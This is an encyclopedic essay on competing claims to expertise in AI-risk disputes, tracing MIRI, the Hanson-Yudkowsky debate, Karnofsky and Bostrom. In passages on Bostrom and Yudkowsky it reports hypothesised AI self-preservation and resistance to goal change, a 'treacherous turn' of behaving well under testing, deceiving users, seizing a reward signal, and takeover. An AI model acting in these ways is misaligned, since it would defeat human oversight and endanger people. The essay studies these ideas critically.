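# Practitioner authority and outside critique in disputes over AI risk

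## What expertise on AI risk could mean, and how it can be tested

AI risk means the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. These range from faults and misuse of systems already on sale to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since the 2000s, people have disagreed about how large these risks are and, almost as often, about who is entitled to judge them. An engineer might dismiss a philosopher who has never trained a model, and a critic might reply that the engineer's salary depends on optimism. Both rely on a view of what expertise is, usually without stating it.

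Four groups do most of the arguing about AI risk. Lab engineers design and train systems in companies, above all in frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Academic researchers study and develop the same methods in universities, usually with far less computing power. Both groups are practitioners of machine learning, the technique of fitting software to data that underlies nearly all current AI. Philosophers examine arguments about goals, rationality and value. Outside critics judge AI or its risks publicly without building frontier systems. They include linguists, psychologists, journalists and self-taught theorists, some of them alarmed and some sceptical.

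People move between these groups. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spent most of his career in universities, worked at Google for a decade and left in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. Amanda Askell has a doctorate in philosophy and went on to work at Anthropic on the character of its models. A person can also be a practitioner and an outside critic at once, such as a professor of machine learning who has never trained a frontier model and writes newspaper columns about AI risk.

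### The questions inside "AI risk"

Much of the quarrel over authority comes from treating several questions as one:

- **Timing:** how soon will AI systems reach given capabilities, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work?
- **Behaviour:** what do trained systems actually do, including in conditions their makers did not foresee?
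- **Uptake:** how will firms, governments, criminals and ordinary users put the systems to use?
- **Catastrophe:** how likely is a disaster on the scale of a whole society or of the species?
- **Acceptability:** how much risk should people accept, in return for what, and who decides?

Experience of building AI is most relevant to questions about how it behaves, because engineers watch systems learn and fail every day. It also helps with short-term forecasts of AI progress, since someone inside a frontier lab knows what is in training, how much computing power is on order and which ideas have stopped yielding gains. The advantage shrinks for a forecast twenty years out, which depends on investment, politics and discoveries that nobody has yet made. The uptake of AI is closer to the work of economists and historians of technology. The risk of catastrophe depends on behaviour, timing and uptake,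 and on how states and rivals act under pressure. When the question is what risk is acceptable, an engineer can say what a safeguard would require, but has no better claim than any other citizen to judge whether it is worth it.

### Doing the work and speaking the language

Sociologists of science have terms for these differences. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) asked why anyone should value scientists' advice once sociology had made it hard to claim that scientists have special access to the truth. They answered that the advice is valuable because of scientists' experience. They distinguished contributory expertise, the skill needed to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough command of the field's language to discuss it competently without doing the work. They drew the idea of interactional expertise from their own field, where sociologists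 learn to talk with physicists but rarely do physics.

Neither contributory nor interactional expertise requires a formal qualification. Collins and Evans's standard example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how the sheep lived and how rainwater behaved on the fells, in some respects better than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans count the farmers as a second group of specialists, without degrees. By the same reasoning, a person who has spent years finding inputs that make chatbots misbehave has contributory expertise in how they behave, whatever that person studied. A journalist or philosopher who has talked with engineers for as long may have interactional expertise, enough to follow the evidence and question it.

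Collins and Evans's scheme gives eminent scientists less authority than it first appears to. It allows for "referred expertise", which lets someone who has worked in one science manage a project in a related one, and the head of a lab or a professor who built an earlier generation of systems may well have it. But Collins and Evans hold that scientists, as scientists, have nothing special to offer on technical decisions outside their own specialism. They add that people just outside the core of a dispute tend to become certain sooner than the people in it, because they hear only a condensed version. A confident claim about frontier models, whether reassuring or alarming, therefore deserves less weight than the speaker's fame suggests when it comes from a famous computer scientist who does not work on them.

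Collins and Evans also sort sciences by whether specialists can be expected to agree. In some disputes specialists have not yet agreed but probably will, and questions about how a particular AI model behaves seem to be of this kind. In what Collins and Evans call reflexive historical sciences, such as the study of global warming, they expect no agreement, because the system is too complex to model and people's own actions change the result. The likelihood of an AI catastrophe seems to fall in this second group, since governments that heed a warning may prevent the catastrophe. For such cases Collins and Evans want specialists in politics and policy to join scientists in the technical discussion. They keep that discussion separate from the political decision, in which citizens take part by right and need no expertise. How much risk is acceptable is part of the political decision.

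### Drawing the line

People in a dispute usually decide who the experts are without waiting for a theory of expertise. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists publicly credit science with selected qualities to set it apart from other activities. He called this boundary work. Professions use it to expand into areas that others claim, to shut out rivals by calling them amateurs or pseudo-scientists, and to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences.

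His example of scientists protecting their autonomy is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, written when officials wanted to restrict scientific publication for fear of helping the Soviet military. The panel separated basic research from its applications when it argued against controls, but stressed the link between them when it argued for resources. An AI company would be doing much the same if it told investors that its models were world-changing and told regulators that they were ordinary software.

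Both sides of the AI dispute draw boundaries around who counts as credible. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists labels that sceptics had attached to people who worry about advanced AI, among them "pseudoscientific", "crypto-religious" and "AI weenies". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers the danger grave, calls web developers and psychologists who comment on the subject "non-experts". He calls established AI researchers "wrong experts", on the grounds that skill in developing AI is different from skill in making it safe. He compares them to an authority on cement, who need not know where to put a building's emergency exits.

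Recognising boundary work does not settle who is right. The Edinburgh anatomists Gieryn describes had reputations to protect when they kept phrenologists out of the city's scientific institutions, but phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, was still wrong. The "wrong experts" claim therefore has to be judged on its merits. It is strongest as a negative claim, that building a system does not by itself make anyone competent to judge its dangers.

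The positive half of the argument, that AI safety researchers are therefore the right experts, is weaker. Yampolskiy compares them to oncologists, whose opinion on cancer people rightly prefer to a lawyer's. But oncologists treat patients and learn whether they recover, whereas Yampolskiy concedes that superintelligent systems do not exist and that nobody can yet test their safety. A safety researcher's judgment about the likelihood of catastrophe is therefore as untested as an engineer's.

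### The case for practitioners and the case against

The case for practitioner authority begins with the sound premise that practitioners have tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Collins and Evans observe that the researchers at the core of a specialism have no extra qualifications, only long experience within a small group. Anyone who has only read papers about training large models lacks some of what the people who train them know.

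The next premise is access, since lab staff can see unreleased models, abandoned training runs and internal test results. A 1984 demonstration shows the value of such knowledge. Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman invited television viewers to conclude that the transport was safe. As Collins and Evans recount, other experts noticed details that viewers were in no position to see. The wagon under the flask had no wheels and the track stopped at the point of impact, both of which may have made the crash gentler. The specialists who caught the problem were independent of the flask's owners, who had staged the test. The value of access is therefore a reason to let skilled people examine the labs' models and records, and those people need not be the builders.

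Practitioners also see their systems fail, which corrects theories that a philosopher could hold for years without testing. One version of this argument is that nobody can make a thing safe before it exists. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments, quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". They answer that safety researchers had published a good deal anyway, and that AI systems already interact with the world. The second answer is better, and it has grown stronger as researchers have gained capable systems to experiment on.

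The last premise, usually unstated, is that all this knowledge applies to the risk under discussion. It largely does when the risk concerns the behaviour of present models. It applies to catastrophic risk only to the extent that future systems resemble present ones and that the outcome depends on the systems rather than on the people and states that use them.

Practitioners are gatekeeping when they treat a critic's lack of engineering work as a reason to ignore what the critic says. Yampolskiy classes the complaint "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders" as a biased objection. This is too hasty, because whether someone writes code is fair evidence of whether they know how training goes wrong, though it is poor evidence of how well they reason about international competition. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go further and classify sceptical views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which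 assumes that the sceptics are mistaken.

Opponents of practitioner authority start from the point that experts are narrowly specialised. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses the title phrase to describe experts passing judgment in a field where they lack competence. His opening example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. On Ballantyne's account, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions, which he calls hybridized questions, require evidence or skills from several fields. For example, explaining what killed the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography.

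Estimating the likelihood of an AI catastrophe requires knowledge of at least machine learning, computer security, economics and international politics, so an engineer or philosopher who gives a confident figure is trespassing on other fields. Ballantyne thinks it can be proper to investigate a question outside one's competence even where it would be wrong to hold a confident opinion on it. The premise that expertise is narrow is therefore a reason for every group to be less certain, and it gives outside critics no advantage.

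A more familiar complaint is that practitioners have a financial interest in playing down the risks. Yampolskiy points to the salaries, stock options and reputations that depend on unobstructed development, and compares AI companies to tobacco and oil firms that denied the harm their products did. Such interests are a good reason to discount an unsupported assurance, but they do not refute an argument whose steps others can check. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the warnings of extinction that several heads of frontier labs have given. Some critics read those warnings as advertising for a powerful product, while others read them as testimony against the speaker's own interest. Financial interest alone is not enough to determine which reading is right.

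Critics of AI also have interests, in grants, book sales and public attention. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy deny that safety research is a scheme to raise money, arguing that humanity would be better off if the problem proved easy and the researchers lost their jobs. Even if that is true, the need to earn a living could still influence the researchers' judgment.

Agreement inside an AI lab partly reflects who applied to work there. People who think frontier AI is intolerably dangerous are less likely to take a job building it, and so are people who think it is a dead end. Selection also affects organisations devoted to preventing catastrophe, since few people join them without already being worried. Together, the objections justify discounting what practitioners say on some questions, but they don't show that anyone else judges better.

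### How a novice can choose

Most people who must take a position on AI risk, including legislators, cannot evaluate the technical arguments. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked whether novices can have good grounds for trusting one expert over a rival, and named five kinds of evidence that could help them decide.

A novice can judge experts partly by the arguments they give. The novice often cannot check the premises, but can notice when one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as an indirect sign of expertise, but warns that quick, polished answers may come from practice in debating.

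Another is agreement from further experts. Here the arithmetic matters, because open letters and surveys invite people to count heads. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement then doubles the odds that the claim is true. What a second expert adds is the following ratio:

*P(second endorses, given that the first does and the claim is true) ÷ P(second endorses, given that the first does and the claim is false)*

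If the second expert judges independently and is equally reliable, the ratio is 2 and the odds have risen fourfold. If the second expert always follows the first, both probabilities equal 1, the ratio is 1 and the endorsement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if the second follows the first only some of the time, but equally often whether the claim is true or false. A thousand signatures from people who learned their views from the same few books or colleagues may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent judgments, whether the signatories are worried about AI risk or dismissive of it.

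The novice can also consult what Goldman calls meta-experts, people who assess the experts themselves. Credentials record such assessments. In AI, they mostly certify the ability to do machine learning, so a novice who relies on them can still choose the wrong experts on AI risk.

The fourth kind of evidence concerns experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice then has no unbiased insider to ask.

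The remaining kind of evidence, which Goldman thinks is perhaps the best, is a track record. Many claims that only experts can make in advance are easy to check afterwards. A novice in 2000 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will know. Someone who is repeatedly right about such claims must have some method that others lack. Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find these records. They have become easier to find for AI, since both builders and critics have been making dated public predictions for years.

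### Where experience teaches, and how to keep score

A track record shows that someone has been right, but not whether their line of work tends to produce good judgment. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about the value of expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when to trust it. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and people must have had long practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Fire commanders and nurses often meet both conditions, while stock-pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions are met.

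The five questions fare very differently under this test.

| Question | Is the environment regular? | Is feedback prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Partly. Average performance has tended to rise with computing power, but particular abilities have arrived unexpectedly. | Within months for the next model, after decades for distant milestones. |
| Behaviour | Largely, within one family of models. A new training method can break the pattern. | Within hours or days for faults that tests reveal. Slow or absent for rare or concealed ones. |
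| Uptake | Weakly. Laws, prices and habits keep changing. | Over years, and mixed with many other causes. |
| Catastrophe | No. There is no series of past cases to learn from. | None before the event. |
| Acceptability | The condition does not apply to a choice between values. | No outcome could mark the choice as correct. |

An engineer's hunch that a training run is about to fail deserves trust, but the same engineer's hunch about extinction deserves only as much trust as the argument behind it. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks often fail to notice when they have moved on to a task where they have no skill. This mistake is unusually easy for AI engineers to make because both kinds of judgment concern the same systems.

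The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed how badly experts can forecast where feedback is poor. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were no more accurate than well-read people forecasting outside their own field. Forecasters who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them did better than those who explained events with one big theory.

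The finding is relevant to uptake and to the political side of catastrophe, but has little to do with how models behave, which Tetlock never asked his experts about. He later identified superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Researchers have since compared their forecasts about AI with those of domain experts, who were chosen for their knowledge of the subject.

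Comparisons of this kind usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone stated and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In an invented example, an engineer and a critic each forecast whether a new model will pass 90 per cent on some benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, by the end of the year. The engineer says 0.9 and the critic 0.6. The model passes, so the engineer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the critic (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, where lower is better. They also forecast whether half of all law firms will be paying for the model by then. The engineer says 0.8 and the critic 0.3. Fewer than half are, so the engineer scores 0.64 and the critic 0.09. Over both questions the engineer averages 0.325 and the critic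 0.125. The critic has the better overall record even though the engineer did better on the capability question, so an average over mixed questions can hide who is better at which kind of question.

The score works only for questions whose outcome is known, and it distinguishes poorly between forecasters when the event is rare. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 10 per cent and another at 1 per cent. If no catastrophe occurs, they score 0.01 and 0.0001, and the second forecaster's lower score is better. Yet even if the true risk were 10 per cent a year, the second forecaster would score better in nine years out of ten. Researchers therefore score people on nearer questions, such as benchmark results, and must then argue separately that skill at those questions carries over to forecasting catastrophe.

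## The Singularity Institute and established AI researchers, 2000 to 2012

The argument that AI could cause human extinction developed mostly outside computer science departments. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer of about 20 with no degree, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit intended to speed up the development of machine intelligence. He then came to fear what an intelligent machine might do. By 2005, when the Institute moved to Silicon Valley, it was focusing on risks that most AI researchers ignored. It relied on donations, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley. In 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

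The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005, supplied much of the argument for caring about extinction risk. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, then 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives are still to come. Extinction would prevent all of them. On this reasoning, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than almost anything else a donor could fund.

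The statistician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky expected such a machine to pursue some goal of its own. He argued that the things people value are a tiny part of all possible goals, so unless its designers took great care, the machine would remake the world in ways people could not survive. He called a machine with suitable goals "Friendly AI", and the Institute hoped to work out how to build one.

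Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave AI risk about three and a half pages in their standard AI textbook. But the Institute's writers published mostly on blogs and in volumes edited by philosophers, where few machine-learning researchers would have come across their argument.

### The profession's panel

In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society for AI researchers, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, all prominent in machine learning or robotics, and Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. The panel's task included responding to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom were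 not members.

An AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 2009. The group photograph in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* shows nineteen members. Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) welcomed the symbolism of the shared venue but thought the two situations differed. They wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, while AI had made "relatively graceful" progress that its own scientists often found disappointing.

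In this interim report the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. They attributed the worry to lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers, and named Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov but nobody from the Institute. This was boundary work in Gieryn's sense, since it placed the argument outside science before anyone had examined its steps. The subgroup on control wanted to tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to share the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". The chairs did not give those reasons, estimate the likelihood or reply to Good's reasoning, so readers could not check why eminent researchers held these views about catastrophe.

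The panel was more useful on other questions. Its members wanted research on verifying how complex systems behave, which the Institute's supporters had reason to welcome, and some asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion". They also warned that criminals and hostile governments might build malware that learns and reasons. The chairs knew of no such attempt at the time, but attackers now use AI routinely.

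Selman later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides, that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that panellists felt they were alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. Five years after the meeting, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machines were beginning to see and hear. Selman added that the field had not anticipated the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks altogether. The panel had been calm partly because its members saw slow progress around them. Practitioners should be best at judging that kind of evidence, but it misled them about the next five years.

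### Hanson against Yudkowsky

While the panel was at work, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, both outside the profession, were arguing about an intelligence explosion in far more detail. Hanson had done AI research in the 1980s but was by then an economist at George Mason University. They debated on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. MIRI published the exchanges as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the book, MIRI introduced Yudkowsky, its own employee, as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement", a rank no independent body had given him.

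Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a sudden, local leap in which one AI system would improve its own design, use its greater ability to improve the design again, and within weeks or hours become far more capable than anything else in the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades. Growth might become very fast, but the whole economy would share in it.

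The disagreement was mainly about how easily improvements spread between AI projects. If a discovery in one project works in others, competitors can copy or buy it, and no project stays far ahead. But if systems are too different for discoveries to transfer, each project keeps its own gains and builds on them. Computing power mattered for a similar reason. A program that needs only better algorithms could improve itself unnoticed in a basement, while one that needs more hardware has to get it from someone.

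*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate began, combs some 700 pages for predictions that events have since tested. These are the clearest:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky was right. Systems that learn from data have far surpassed it. |
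| Which comes first, AI or computer emulations of scanned human brains? | Emulations, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky was right, though both men were very unsure. |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Hanson was right. Engineers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another. |
| Do improvements in one project help others? | Yes | Rarely | Hanson was right. Most leading systems use the same basic design, the transformer. |
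| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson was closer. Growth in computing power drove much of the progress after 2012. |

Yudkowsky had made the very bold guess that a mind about as capable as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power that researchers used for training runs doubled roughly every six months.

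The review gives Hanson a slight lead, but that depends on which predictions one counts, and the table understates some of his failures. He expected AI that could use Cyc to arrive well before AI that could use ordinary human writing, and he dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Large language models learned from ordinary writing, through a method very like the one he dismissed.

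AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's lab DeepMind, learned the board game Go without studying any human games and passed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) claimed the result as evidence for his views that a better design could beat a large stock of knowledge and that one lab could pull ahead of the rest. It is fair evidence for the first claim, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate its own practice, which it cannot do for most of what people know about the world. In the same essay, Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted the original AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

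Yudkowsky and Hanson rarely attached probabilities to dated events, so their forecasts can't be given a Brier score. The evidence also doesn't settle their main question. AI now does a growing share of the research that improves AI, which is the process Yudkowsky had in mind, but this happens inside a few very large companies that are rarely more than months ahead of one another. Yudkowsky had pictured a small project, while Hanson had pictured a market of firms supplying specialised components.

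The track record has nonetheless become part of the argument over Yudkowsky's authority, including among people who share his concerns. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, for example, draws attention to the weaker parts of his record because newcomers to his community tended not to know about them. It criticizes the habit of adopting his probability of doom on trust, and his arguments have to be judged separately.

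### Karnofsky's case against the Institute

Holden Karnofsky ran GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him about the Institute. For years he thought he was unqualified to judge it. When he did raise objections, some of the Institute's supporters attributed them to a layman's misunderstanding. He published them anyway on 11 May 2012 in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), where he asked whether the Institute's argument was sound and whether its staff were the right people to act on it.

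Karnofsky's first objection assumed that the Institute had built an AI it believed to be Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most able and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because the proof might contain an error, the definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI's model of the world might be flawed. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that this plan allowed no second attempt.

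Karnofsky then proposed a safer kind of AI, which would act as a tool rather than an agent. Like ordinary software, both kinds would calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent, the kind that Yudkowsky feared, would then carry out the action, while a tool would display it with its expected results and leave the decision to the user. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and nothing in that process rewards tricking the user into taking it. Karnofsky thought that advanced AI would probably work in the same way, and that researchers could use it to study safety before anyone built an agent. He complained that the Institute simply assumed AI would be an agent.

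Finally, he doubted that theory written so early would ever apply. He thought specialised tools might transform the world before general AI arrived, or the distinction between an intelligent system and a friendly one might disappear in practice, since programmers already judge software by whether it does what they want. He put the chance that the distinction would prove irrelevant or close to meaningless at over 90 per cent.

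Karnofsky also questioned the Institute's credibility. He expected claims of such importance, if well argued, to attract more impressive endorsements. The investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the Institute, but he gathered from their public talks that they disagreed with its specific views. In his view, its staff believed themselves unusually rational but lacked the achievements he would expect from such people, and they had avoided tests of their ability, such as making a product that people would buy. He also noted that the Institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's budget.

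These are reasonable grounds for withholding a donation, which was the decision Karnofsky faced, but much weaker grounds for doubting that AI is dangerous, because a badly run charity can be right about its cause. Karnofsky recognized the difference and called reducing existential risk a promising field for donors.

### The replies

The Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the critique and largely agreed. He accepted the complaints about past competence and conceded that the Institute had not clearly answered the other complaints in writing. The Institute said it had not tried very hard to get endorsements.

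Yudkowsky's main objection to the tool proposal, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, was that "show the user a plan" sounds safe only because it is stated in English. A programmer has to specify for the machine what counts as a good explanation, and each way of doing so can go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the machine reports, accurately, that death is near and certain. It gives this answer because it predicts that the user will respond by suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. A rule that rewarded good results instead of accurate reports would give the machine a reason to deceive. He added that users could not always check the advice, since even a chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions.

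He also denied that tools were the natural form of software. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs buy shares without human approval. His argument was stronger on this point, and later events supported it. The chatbots of the early 2020s were closer to Karnofsky's tools than to the goal-driven machine in the Institute's writings, but commercial pressure soon led companies to give the same models the ability to act and sell them as agents.

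Yudkowsky ended by claiming expertise in judging which AI designs are safe, a skill he argued takes years of study and in which the world needed specialists. As evidence he cited AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Yudkowsky said that Hutter, after discussions with Institute staff, accepted that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward signal. If so, the outsiders had found a flaw in an academic's work, and he came to accept it. That is good evidence of skill at analysing formal designs, but it shows little about how engineers would build AI, and deep learning produced systems that looked nothing like AIXI.

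### Karnofsky changes his mind

Karnofsky (2016) reversed his position on AI risk in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He explained why at greater length in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he had helped to create out of GiveWell. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has its experts, and that if they ignored the Institute they must have strong counterarguments. His best guess was that the experts had the tool argument in mind.

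He found no sign of this. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience in 2014, the published criticisms did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher use the tool argument. He had also learned more about machine learning, and now suspected that agents might be easier to build than tools. He involved practitioners in his inquiries from early on. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that in 2013 he took two scientific advisers, one of whom was Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, to a meeting with MIRI.

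A small calculation shows why the experts' silence had misled him. Suppose an expert who studied the argument would have a 50% chance of endorsing it if it were sound and a 10% chance if it were not. If every expert had studied it, a given expert's silence would be 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if the argument were unsound as if it were sound. If only one in ten had studied it, the ratio would fall to 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, and the silence would be almost no evidence against the argument.

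Karnofsky concluded that no academic field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on the dangers of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. The first conclusion fits the subject, which raises both technical and social questions. The second is a poor reason to defer to anyone, since long thought without feedback can entrench a mistake. Karnofsky was also growing closer to effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers in which concern about AI was common, and he acknowledged that this had made him more willing to trust its arguments. His change of mind led to Open Philanthropy grants to MIRI of almost $10 million in 2019 and 2020.

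### The 2025 book and its reviewers

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligent AI made by anything like present methods would kill everyone. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until it performs well, so they do not choose the goals it ends up with. Yudkowsky compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving surviving children, though most people do not try to have as many as they can.

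Some of the hostility was aimed at the authors. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, likened the book to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker's review in *The Atlantic* ran under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", a charge that such writers serve other people's interests. Neither description helps a reader judge whether training an AI resembles evolution.

Other reviewers addressed the book's argument. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that it still depends on the sudden leap that Yudkowsky had defended against Hanson. She argued that if AI improves gradually, engineers can find and correct failures in weaker systems before they build one whose failure would be fatal. The book's defenders replied that one danger remains even if AI improves slowly, because an AI that learns to think better may revise its own goals along the way.

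The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, criticised the comparison with evolution, arguing that developers can observe an AI system in many different situations and correct it much more precisely than natural selection could correct an animal. His objection is strong for faults that testing reveals, but weaker if a capable system can recognise a test and behave well only during it. Experiments on trained models can help establish whether systems do that.

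## Bostrom's "Superintelligence" and the reply from machine learning, 2014 to 2019

Much of the reasoning in Yudkowsky and Soares's book had appeared eleven years earlier in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom (2014) argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could destroy them even if nobody had designed it to do harm. His argument concerned how such a machine would behave, though nobody had yet built one. He was cautious about dates, noting that since the 1940s enthusiasts had often placed human-level AI about twenty years away, and that the expected date had receded by a year every year.

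### Bostrom's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The first superintelligent machine might gain such a lead that no rival or government could stop it.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind or wise. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Certain means are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources or staying switched on. This is the claim of instrumental convergence.
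4. People depend on resources that such a machine could use, and their bodies are made of usable matter. A machine that gathered resources without limit could therefore wipe them out.

The theory of goals comes from an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Bostrom reasoned that an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to resist changes to its goal. Bostrom credited the idea to Stephen Omohundro, who had written in 2008 of "basic drives" in AI, but thought the word "drives" was misleading. He observed that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

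In a passage published separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom argues that engineers cannot rely on testing a machine before release to show that it is safe. He imagines years in which smarter machines keep proving safer, with driverless cars crashing less and military robots causing less collateral damage. Researchers then test a more general AI in isolation, and its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows. But a machine with harmful goals would also behave well while it was weak, since good behaviour would get it released. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops behaving well the treacherous turn.

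This argument challenged practitioners' best credential, that they see how systems actually behave. If a dangerous machine would pass a test as reliably as a safe one, passing the test is no evidence of safety. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) pointed out that, by this reasoning, no amount of good behaviour could rule out a treacherous turn, and a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its abilities. Practitioners have good reason to distrust a claim that no test could count against. The claim becomes easier to test if researchers can examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

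### Famous supporters

Most people heard the warning from celebrities in other fields. In August 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Late that year the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a warning that a World Science Festival event later played before introducing its panellists. In January 2015 Bill Gates told Reddit users that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned (Quartz, *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*).

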